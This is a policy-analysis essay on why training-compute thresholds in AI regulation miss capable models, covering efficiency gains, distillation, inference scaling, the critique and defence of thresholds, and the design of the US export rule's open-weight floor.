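A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations can be as capable as the models officials had in mind when they chose that threshold. Counting the models above the threshold does not reveal this under-inclusion. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 81 models will exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028. A government could collect a report on every one of them and still not learn about a better model trained with a tenth of the compute.

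Developers can get more capability from a given amount of training compute by improving their methods, by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a finished model compute for longer before it replies. A single model may benefit from all three, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

Showing that a smaller model has caught up with a larger one requires a common measure of ability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 tests into a single score. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150. The index measures general ability and gives little information about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, but thresholds are based on the assumption that this danger rises with general ability.

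### Better algorithms

Developers improve training in many small ways, such as removing duplicates and poor material from the data, changing the model's design and finding better ways to adjust the weights. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) explains why training can still improve a lot. Standard training shows the model every example equally often and minimises its average error. Even a small model learns the common patterns early, so a much larger one uses most of its extra capacity on rare cases.

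Few researchers have measured the pace of improvement. One group, Ho and colleagues, used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well halves about every eight months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3, and their range of 5 to 14 months per halving allows anything from 1.8 to 5.3. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford uses a consistent figure in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He writes that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been falling about fourfold a year, through better algorithms and cheaper hardware together. Hardware prices account for a factor of about 1.4, which leaves 2.9 for the algorithms. (He takes the fourfold figure from Epoch AI, whose researchers also worked on the 2024 estimate, so this is not independent confirmation.)

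Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI has put the rate at about a factor of 6 a year, with wide uncertainty. Estimates of catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability, range from a factor of 16 to a factor of 60 a year. What a fixed threshold means after three years depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed in October 2026 to match 10^26 in October 2023 |
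|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The starting point is hypothetical because nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations when the executive order introduced the threshold. If the compute needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would have dropped below the EU's 10^25 by the end of 2025, and a run that would have cost $70 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed would now cost about $2.6 million. The last row is not believable, because a single A100 chip at full speed could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about two and a half weeks, and nobody trains a model as capable as a giant 2023 one that way. A catch-up rate may describe a few months in which followers copy a leader, but it can't be compounded for years.

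The next table shows why the estimates differ so much. Both the compute estimates and the scores come from Epoch AI.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Index score | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 124.6 | 119.0–127.1 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 125.3 | 119.7–126.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 |
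| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.9 × 10^24 | 129.1 | 122.9–130.7 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139.1 | 136.4–140.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 141.8 | 139.7–143.1 |

Qwen2-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, roughly matched GPT-4 fifteen months later with a seventh of the compute, an efficiency gain of 4.7 times a year. DeepSeek-V2, from another Chinese company, came almost as close a month before Qwen2-72B with about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, a gain of 14 times a year. Qwen2.5-72B equalled Meta's Llama 3.1-405B after only two months with a fifth of the compute, which works out to more than 10,000 times a year. That is too fast to be the rate at which better methods are discovered. Alibaba used its compute more efficiently than Meta did, and any comparison of a leader with its most efficient follower will include such differences between companies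 as well as real progress.

Hooker makes the same general point with the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion weights rose from 38.6% to 77.2% in about two years. She also notes that Llama 3-8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many weights. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because the thresholds count operations, not weights. Llama 3-8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion, so by the usual formula Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Part of the gain on the leaderboard came from training small models for longer, which also increases their training compute.

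### Distillation

In distillation, a developer has a large "teacher" model answer many questions and then trains a smaller "student" on the answers. The student can learn more from a worked solution to a maths problem than from a random web page, and it doesn't have to repeat the teacher's long training. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a student nearly as capable as its teacher may take fewer than 10^25 operations to train and so escape the presumption in the EU's AI Act.

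Whether the teacher's compute counts towards the student's total depends on which law applies. The export rule of January 2025 would have counted it in many cases, while California's definition can be read as excluding it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) treats the question as unsettled even for researchers who only want a consistent statistic.

The student's developer needs the teacher's answers but not its weights. This limits what an export control on weights can prevent, because the 2025 rule left foreign customers free to use American models over the internet, and those customers can save the replies. Enforcement would be difficult in any case. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that American, European and British policy all rely on developers' own compute figures, and that no government has an independent technical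 means of checking whether a developer has used distillation to get around a threshold.

OpenAI's "mini" models give an idea of how capable a model can be with little training compute. Epoch AI thinks that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were each trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, judging by their small size. o4-mini scores 146.4, and the full-sized o3, released on the same day in April 2025, scores 147.1, a difference well within the margin of error. The older o3-mini scores 141.5, which is above Grok 3, a model trained with at least 46 times as much compute if Epoch AI is right. These scores don't prove that distillation made the difference, because all three minis are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering, and part of their advantage comes from that extra work.

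### More computation per answer

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to ask a model the same question many times. Suppose it solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts, and a program can check whether a solution works. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The extra attempts don't change the model's weights or its official training compute. Without a reliable check, the user has no way to pick out a correct answer. This is one reason extra inference helps most in mathematics and programming, where answers can often be checked.

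A model can also write out a long chain of intermediate steps, search a database before answering, or read several books' worth of material supplied with the question. Hooker is particularly concerned about the last of these, since a user could supply sensitive biological data that wasn't in the model's training data.

Ord offers a rule of thumb for converting inference into training. Multiplying the compute spent on a task by ten often improves the result as much as multiplying pre-training by somewhere between three and ten, and he takes 0.7 of a power of ten as typical:

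effective training compute ≈ training compute × (inference multiplier)^0.7

A model trained with 10^24 operations and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 operations, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Even at the low end of his range, it would perform like a model trained with 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold and a hundred times its own training compute.

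He acknowledges that many techniques stop helping well before a multiplier of 10,000, and that it takes skilled researchers to push past that point. But he notes that OpenAI had already shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on one set of puzzles. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer with 10,000 times the compute costs $100, which is too expensive for everyday use. That price would not deter someone who needs only a few very good answers, and the misuse that worries governments may well require only a few.

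Adding inference compute to the threshold would change what the law regulates. Ord describes a compute threshold as a way to identify dangerous objects, but the amount of inference depends on how a model is used, so the same weights could be above the threshold one day and below it the next. He tentatively suggests a lower threshold instead, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this would be more complicated and leave fewer clear lines.

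In September 2026 *Beyond Training* found that the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging code of practice did not address inference. The American state laws also use training compute as their trigger. Developers of models above the line do have duties after release, such as reporting serious incidents, but no amount of inference brings a model under the law if its training compute is too low. *Beyond Training* lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that companies already sell or use the technology behind 15 of them. But none of the 20 would be adequate against a government that runs the model itself, and monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

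Some inference compute ends up in the training total. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. It began with a model that could judge a position without searching ahead. Two copies then played 25,000 games against each other, searching through thousands of possible continuations to improve each move. DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen, so that it could find such moves without the search, and then repeated the cycle with the improved model. A language-model developer can similarly train a new model on the best long solutions from the previous one. The EU's wording would count the compute used to generate that data, so this route is less of a loophole than long reasoning at the time of use.

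### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times as much training compute as the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to keep up the pattern. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Epoch AI judged that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

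GPT-5 was nevertheless much more capable. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2, GPT-4.5 at 137.6 and GPT-5 at 150.0. GPT-4.5 gained 11 points over GPT-4 in two years, with three times as much compute by Epoch AI's rough figures. GPT-5 gained another 12 points in less than six months, probably with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributes the reversal to post-training, the stages that follow the main run. Until 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New techniques for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If a model cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, tripling the post-training spending would raise the total by 2%. A threshold that counts every operation, as California's does, would include that 2% increase in compute but would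 not measure the resulting gain in capability.

Epoch AI estimates that the same techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training produce a model that performs as well as the $202 million one. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between tests. GPT-5 also reasons at length before answering, which GPT-4.5 did not do, so the 12-point difference in their scores reflects both better training and more inference.

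It is harder to say which side of 10^26 either model falls on. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 but has low confidence in the figure. When developers disclose little, it estimates training compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average and sometimes by a factor of 5. If the GPT-4.5 estimate is too low by a factor of 2.2, the true figure is 1.4 × 10^26. The method is also likely to underestimate the compute of a model that performed poorly for its size, and Transformer quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI was unhappy with how GPT-4.5 compared with a smaller Anthropic model at coding. Epoch AI gives no number for GPT-5, but if its estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, the highest-scoring model in the world in August 2025 was below the American threshold.

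GPT-5 may be an exception. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had chosen a smaller model mainly because it was in a hurry and had not yet learned to apply the new techniques at full scale. It also thought post-training was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, and further gains would then require a larger total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in September 2026, but there is no public compute figure, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

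### The argument against compute thresholds

Hooker published her paper in July 2024, two months before the first reasoning models. Her argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A threshold on training compute can only work if risk rises with training compute in a stable way.
2. The relationship is unstable, because better data, post-training and inference add ability while adding little or nothing to the count.
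3. Researchers cannot predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute, so nobody can justify one number over another.
4. The rules define the count so loosely that developers can arrange to stay below it.
5. A fixed number is therefore likely to miss the models that matter.

Events have supported her on the unstable relationship. By Epoch AI's estimate, the new reasoning techniques alone were worth about ten times more pre-training.

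Hooker is also largely right that nobody can justify a particular number. When the Bureau of Industry and Security later defended 10^26, it named no ability that appears at that point. Her best example is the executive order's separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM used six times that much compute without appearing any more dangerous than earlier ones. Galactica, a general science model that can also work with biological sequences, was not subject to the lower threshold because most of its training data was not biological. A developer could deliberately avoid that threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total.

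Her complaint about loose definitions is less persuasive now, because the export rule settled several of the questions she raised, including how to treat synthetic data and further training of someone else's model. She also asks whether a model that uses only some of its weights for each token should count all of them. The shortcut formula leaves this ambiguous, but the chips perform a definite number of operations during the training run. Her harder question is about systems in which several models, each below the threshold, work together. None of the compute thresholds addresses such systems.

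Hooker calls existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This criticism is serious for a rule that relies on the threshold to prevent harm, but weaker for one that uses it to decide whom to ask for information.

### The first-filter defence

Heim and Koessler concede most of Hooker's premises but say that her paper lacks nuance about what thresholds should do. In their scheme, training compute is used only to choose which models get a closer look. Tests of the finished model then determine what precautions its developer must take, and the developer can drop them if the model proves harmless. Heim and Koessler point out that other regulators work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a pollutant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a full risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online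 platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

They also argue that the alternatives are worse as a first step. A regulator can't test a model before it exists, and a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test. "Effective compute" would address efficiency directly by adjusting the raw count for better algorithms, but researchers don't agree on how to calculate it, and a company would have to reveal its methods before anyone could verify the result. Hooker's own proposal, an index of several risk measures with a cut-off that moves each year, has much the same problems as testing if its measures include test results.

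This two-stage approach handles over-inclusion well, because the second stage can release a harmless model that the first stage caught. It doesn't help with under-inclusion, because nobody tests a model that the first stage missed. European law partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. California's law has no equivalent provision.

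Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower than seemed necessary, in case better post-training later raised the abilities of models already below it. By Epoch AI's estimate, reasoning techniques used up that whole margin within months. Heim and Koessler also thought post-training was unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with orders of magnitude more compute. A tenfold gain is only one order of magnitude, so they were not clearly wrong about post-training alone. The compute gap can be much wider when better pre-training is combined with reasoning, as with o3-mini and Grok 3.

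Lowering the threshold would bring some of these models back in, but it would also widen coverage overall. By Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about twice as many models at the end of 2028 as one of 10^26. Even a threshold of 10^25 would be too high to keep pace with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency since 2023.

### Do new abilities appear first in the largest runs?

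A training-compute threshold can miss many models and still be useful if the most dangerous abilities always appear first in models above it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* relies on this premise. It accepts that small models sometimes beat large ones but says that frontier language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute".

That stopped being strictly true in 2025. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out the same month and scored slightly higher with about a thirteenth of the compute. Even the top of Epoch AI's range for Claude, 10^26 operations, would be less than a quarter of what xAI used. Epoch AI found that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs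 had been growing about fivefold a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was larger than that but did not clearly outperform its rivals.

New abilities still appear first at a few companies with very large computing budgets, though not always in their largest models. Between September 2024 and June 2026, Epoch AI recorded 13 reasoning models that each set a new high on its index, all from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. GPT-5's final training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, once experiments are included. A rule based on a company's total spending on computation would have covered OpenAI in both cases.

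Smaller models catch up quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Frontier progress has also sped up since reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A government that learns of a dangerous ability from a frontier developer's report may therefore have less than a year to prepare before models that no threshold covers have the same ability.

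## The floor tied to the most advanced open-weight model

Guarding the weights of a closed model achieves little if a better model is free to download. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) allowed for this in its export rule of January 2025. Closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more needed an export licence, but BIS exempted any trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. That amount of computation is the open-weight floor. As open models improved, the floor could rise past 10^26, and closed models below it would no longer need a licence, even if BIS never amended the rule.

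On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office. BIS removed the entry, 4E091, with a replacement rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The floor therefore has to be judged as a design, from the entry's wording and the reasons BIS gave for it.

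### Why a free model exempts a closed one

BIS did not restrict the publication of weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups use them to study safety and develop defences against cyberattacks, small companies build products on them (BIS mentions translation software), and governments can examine them for dangers. BIS also believed that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, because open developers had used less computation and closed developers had better methods that they kept secret.

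Once BIS had decided not to restrict open models, it had little reason to restrict closed models less powerful than the best open one. A hostile government or terrorist group could download that open model, so it would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed one. Exempting those closed models would also make the rule less burdensome for their developers. BIS also expected increasingly powerful models to keep appearing abroad, which would make controls on general-purpose models behind the frontier ineffective.

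This reasoning works best if all models can be ranked on a single scale of ability. In practice, a closed model may trail the best open one on most tests and still be better at the task a thief cares about, such as finding security flaws in software. The reasoning is also about what models can do, but the licence requirement depended on how many operations it took to train them, so BIS had to convert an open model's ability into a number of operations.

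### Operations needed, not operations used

Law firms disagreed about what that number was. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* treats it as the computation used to train the most advanced open model. Perkins Coie describes it as the minimum computation needed to train a model that performs as well as that one.

The control entry supports Perkins Coie. Under a note to the entry, finding the number takes four steps.

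1. Identify the most advanced model that anyone has published.
2. Measure its capability with "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks".
3. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
4. Do not lower the number when methods improve.

A closed model trained with fewer operations than this is exempt. The open model's own training compute isn't used in the calculation, although it is useful evidence for the third step.

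The open models Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-405B are about equally capable, but Llama took almost five times as much computation to train. A floor based on the computation used to train the top model would therefore change almost fivefold depending on which model officials ranked higher, while one based on the computation needed to match that model's capability would stay about the same.

A floor based on computation used would also reward wasteful training. A developer could run an inefficient training process for 10^27 operations, publish the mediocre result as soon as it narrowly topped the benchmarks, and exempt nearly every closed model from the rule. Under the actual wording, the extra operations would not raise the floor.

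Put as a formula, a closed model needed a licence if its training took at least this many operations:

threshold = the higher of 10^26 and N

N is the number of operations needed to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If N is 4 × 10^25, the threshold is 10^26. If N is 3 × 10^26, the threshold is also 3 × 10^26, so a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations can be exported freely.

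The instruction not to lower the number is harder to interpret. BIS wrote that, "to provide certainty", the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Suppose matching the best open model takes 3 × 10^26 operations. A year later, published methods are three times as efficient, so matching the same model takes only 10^26. The number stays at 3 × 10^26, and a company that was free to export a closed model last year still is.

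Now suppose another developer publishes a better open model, B. Matching B would have taken 6 × 10^26 operations with last year's methods and takes 2 × 10^26 with this year's. On one interpretation, officials calculate N for B with current methods but never let it fall, so N remains at 3 × 10^26. On another, they keep using last year's methods, so N rises to 6 × 10^26. The note refers to the most efficient published methods without giving a date, which suggests current ones, and certainty for exporters requires only that N never fall. The first interpretation is therefore more natural, but BIS would have had to confirm it. The second gives a threshold twice as high, and the gap would widen each year.

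BIS described the exemption in two ways in the explanation printed before the rule. It first wrote that the exemption covers closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which on its own suggests comparing test scores. It then summarised the test based on operations, but left out the most efficient published methods and the instruction not to lower the number. The first description fits BIS's reasoning about thieves better, but the entry, which had legal force, contains only the operations test.

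### Further training of an open model

A company can also download an open model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS exempted such a model unless the additional training exceeded the limit in the entry, which Perkins Coie and ArentFox Schiff report as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%, whichever is higher.

The lower limit in the law firm's article on Mondaq, 10^25 or 10%, doesn't match the published rule. The two figures are consistent with each other, since 10% of 10^26 is 10^25, so the firm may have worked from an earlier draft. The 2 × 10^25 in BIS's explanation seems to be a mistake, since 25% of 10^26 is 2.5 × 10^25.

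The firms that agree on 25% disagree about what it is a percentage of. Perkins Coie refers to the total training operations and ArentFox Schiff to those used to train the most advanced open model. In the entry it is 25% of the number defined in the note on the floor, which is N. The limit is then easy to calculate:

permitted extra training = the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 and N ÷ 4

The company may always add up to a quarter of the main threshold. That is 2.5 × 10^25 operations while N is at or below 10^26, and 10^26 operations if N rises to 4 × 10^26.

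The limit matters only if the finished model has reached 10^26 training operations in total, because the entry doesn't apply to models trained with fewer. The total includes the original developer's training, since BIS counted pre-training and everything that followed it.

| Open model's training | Extra training | Total | N | Does the closed result need a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 6.8 × 10^25 | Below 10^26 | No, the total is below 10^26 |
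| 3.8 × 10^25 | 7 × 10^25 | 1.08 × 10^26 | Below 10^26 | Yes, the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Below 10^26 | No, the extra training is within the limit |
| 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | No, the limit is now 10^26 |
| 4 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | Yes, the extra training exceeds 10^26 |

The first two rows use Llama 3.1-405B's training compute. A company that started from Llama would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations before the entry applied, which would have put it far over the limit for extra training. The limit could help a company only if it started from an open model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

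BIS described the permitted training as a "relatively small amount", meant for users who fine-tune open models for beneficial purposes. The amount is small compared with 10^26, but it is more than Epoch AI's estimate for all of GPT-4's training. If the floor rose to 4 × 10^26, a company could use as much computation to improve an open model as the original threshold allowed for training a model from scratch. With the reasoning techniques developed since 2024, that might produce a closed model far better than any open one, and the company could export it without a licence.

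### Who works out the number

To establish that its model was exempt, an exporter could either classify the model itself, relying on guidance on BIS's website or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or send BIS a classification request and wait for an answer. The AI Safety Institute was a Commerce Department body that tested advanced models, and the department has since renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

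BIS's explanation twice describes the best open model "as determined by" the Institute and the Department of Energy, which suggests that they would announce it, but the entry required nothing of them. Exporters could use their opinions "should such opinions have been published", but weren't entitled to one. The entry also didn't mention an exporter's own analysis as a basis for classifying its model. Read strictly, this meant that an exporter with no official guidance or opinion to rely on could only ask BIS. ArentFox Schiff recommended a classification request to clients who found comparing a closed model with an open one daunting.

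This weakens the claim that the threshold adjusted itself. Income-tax brackets can follow consumer prices automatically because a statistical office publishes a price index every month, but nobody publishes N. Although the entry specified the basis for the number, someone still had to calculate and announce it. If the Institute took six months to assess a new open model, the threshold would in practice be six months out of date.

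The calculation also requires judgement, because BIS didn't name the benchmarks or explain how to combine them, and a model that leads on programming may trail on science. Benchmarks also saturate, so the list would need regular changes, and each one could change which open model ranks first.

Estimating the number of operations is harder still. Nobody is going to retrain a leading model by the published method that needs the least computation just to count the operations. Officials would have to infer the number from the test scores of other models. Epoch AI does this for developers that disclose little, and its estimates are off by an average factor of 2.2. If officials estimated 1.4 × 10^26 with a similar error, the true number could easily be anywhere from 6 × 10^25, which would leave the threshold at 10^26, to 3 × 10^26, which would triple it.

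A company knows its own training compute far more precisely than it knows the floor. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, nearly all the doubt about whether the rule applies would come from the floor, which the company can neither measure nor control. A fixed compute threshold lets a developer know in advance whether a rule will cover a model, but with a floor like this one, the developer could be sure only if the model used fewer than 10^26 operations.

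### Four test cases

The wording produces odd results when an open model is trained with unusually high or low compute, withdrawn, or published for tactical reasons. The table gives the threshold in several such cases, assuming N was below 10^26 beforehand.

| What happens | N | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, and no published method could match it for less | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |
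| The same, but published methods could match it with 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| A developer publishes a very efficient model, trained with 3 × 10^25, and its methods | At most 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| The same, but the methods stay secret and the best published ones would need 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 |
| A developer publishes a model that takes 4 × 10^26 to match, then withdraws it | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 |

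Publishing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations may not raise the threshold. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25. If xAI had published Grok 3's weights at once, officials would have had to estimate how little compute someone would need to match it. They could not simply have used Claude's figure, because Anthropic's methods were not public. If published methods were a quarter as efficient as Anthropic's, matching Grok 3 would have taken about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold would have risen to that number rather than 4.6 × 10^26. If they were half as efficient, matching it would have taken less than 10^26 operations, and the threshold would not have moved.

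Suppose an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations slightly outperforms a closed one trained with 4 × 10^26, and its developer publishes the recipe. Anyone could then train an equally good model with 3 × 10^25 operations, so N is no higher than that and the threshold stays at 10^26. The closed model still needs a licence because the entry compares its actual operations with the fewest needed to train a model as good as the open one. If "less powerful" were the test, the closed model would be exempt. By BIS's reasoning, the licence serves no purpose, since anyone who might steal the closed model could download a better one for free.

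If the open developer keeps its methods secret, matching its model by published methods may take 2 × 10^26 operations, and the threshold rises to that number. The closed model, at 4 × 10^26, is still controlled. But an open developer who shares less knowledge raises the threshold more, and nothing in BIS's reasons suggests that it wanted this.

Distillation complicates the count further. BIS included a closed teacher model's training compute when the student learned enough from the teacher's unpublished answers. If the same rules apply to N, matching an open model by copying a closed one would add the closed model's training compute to the count, so officials would look for a published method that avoids it. Copying an open model would add much less, because only the operations that generated the answers would count. A student could learn from the best open model's own answers with a small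 fraction of the original compute, and if the student came out equally capable, N would be tiny. BIS presumably didn't intend to allow this, since the floor would then hardly ever rise, but the entry doesn't exclude it.

Developers sometimes withdraw a model, for instance after discovering a safety problem. The note refers to the most advanced model that "has been" published, so withdrawing a model does not change the floor. This fits BIS's reasoning as long as copies remain in circulation, which they nearly always do. But the entry set no minimum time or number of downloads, so if a developer removed the weights within minutes and nobody had copied them, the threshold would have risen for no good reason.

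Under the general export regulations, "published" means available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. Mondaq notes that an open model's status therefore depends on its licence terms. If a developer let anyone download a model for research but forbade them to pass it on, the model might not count as published. It would then not raise the floor, even though the licence terms would be unlikely to deter a thief. The entry also has no special provision for stolen weights that somebody posts online, although BIS's argument about incentives would apply fully to them.

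A company with several closed models could publish one of them to raise the floor and exempt others, but it would usually lose more than it gained. If its closed models need 1.5, 3 and 8 × 10^26 operations, and its methods are no better than the published ones, publishing the middle model raises the threshold to 3 × 10^26. This exempts the smallest model but not the largest. It also exempts every rival's model below 3 × 10^26 and gives away a product. To exempt its best model, the company would have to publish one at least as good.

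The plan works much better for a company with superior secret methods. Suppose it trained an older model with ordinary methods, using 3 × 10^26 operations, and a newer, much better one with its secret methods, using 2.5 × 10^26. Both need a licence. The company then publishes the older model, which raises N to 3 × 10^26. The newer model took fewer operations, so it becomes exempt, although it is far more capable than anything a thief could download.

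OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are such a pair. Epoch AI thought GPT-5 had probably taken less computation to train than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 12 points higher. Both probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the entry would not have covered either, but a pair trained with ten times as much computation would have fitted the plan.

The weakness of this floor is that N depends on published methods, while a closed developer's total also depends on any secret methods it has. BIS wrote that closed developers' "proprietary algorithmic advances" let them get more ability from the same computation, and gave this as a reason open models were behind. A closed model just under the floor will therefore often be better than the best open model. If secret methods are twice as efficient as published ones, a closed model trained with 2.9 × 10^26 operations is about as good as one trained with 5.8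 × 10^26 using published methods, but a floor of 3 × 10^26 exempts it.

### A threshold that can only rise

Three parts of the design keep the threshold from falling. It cannot go below 10^26, a published model still counts as published after its developer withdraws it, and better methods do not reduce N. BIS could still have lowered the threshold by amending the rule.

There are practical reasons not to lower the threshold. If it fell after a company had legally sent weights to a data centre abroad, the company could no longer copy them to another country without permission. This would do little for security, because the weights would already be abroad. The possibility of a lower threshold would also make it risky to plan an overseas service around a model that is exempt today.

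The drawback is that an old floor becomes too generous as training methods improve. Suppose N is 4 × 10^26 operations when officials calculate it, and methods become three times as efficient over the next year. A closed model trained with just under 4 × 10^26 operations at the end of that year is about as capable as one that would have taken 1.2 × 10^27 at the start. If open models have not improved that much, the closed model is well ahead of them and still exempt. A fixed threshold has the same problem, but the floor makes it worse by raising the threshold to begin with.

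Improving methods can also keep the floor from rising when it should. Officials calculate the number for each new open model with better methods than they had for the last one, so open models can become far more capable while N stands still. BIS expected open models to pull the threshold upwards as they caught up with closed ones. If they catch up through efficiency and not through larger training runs, the floor hardly registers it. (For chips, BIS avoided such calculations by setting foreign data-centre companies' allowances in advance, rising about eightfold between early 2025 and 2027.)

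The entry did not require the best open model to be American. A Chinese company could therefore raise the threshold for American exporters by publishing a strong enough model, and the US government could have prevented this only by changing the rule. Counting foreign models follows from BIS's reasoning, because stealing an American model is pointless when a stronger one can be downloaded, whichever country it comes from. If BIS had counted only American models, American companies would have needed licences for models that any foreign buyer could replace with a free Chinese one.

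A Chinese developer that raised the floor would help its American competitors, which could then store more of their models abroad, closer to foreign customers. It would also help itself if it had closed models trained on chips under American export control, since the entry covered those as well. A foreign government that wanted American weights to be easier to steal might in theory encourage an open-weight release that raised the floor. But it would first have to give away a very good model, and it would gain only from decontrolled American models that were better than the one it gave away.

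BIS wrote that it was not imposing controls on open weights "today" and would keep watching the risks, which left it free to restrict their publication in the United States later. If it had done so, only foreign developers could have raised the floor.

### Where the floor would have stood in 2026

By 2026 the leading candidates for most advanced open-weight model included GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3, all from Chinese developers. An evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could help decide among them, but setting the floor would still require converting a test score into a number of operations.

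One way to estimate this floor is to start from the closed models that open ones have caught up with. Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, so larger open models should be no further behind. If the compute used in the largest training runs grew fourfold per year after Grok 3, the largest run of October 2025 took about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. Suppose that run produced the best model of its time and an open model matched it a year later. The open model would need 4 × 10^26 operations if efficiency improved threefold in that year, 2 × 10^26 if it improved sixfold, and 7.5 × 10^25 if it improved sixteenfold, the low end of the estimates for catch-up progress. The threshold could then be four times the original 10^26, twice that, or unchanged.

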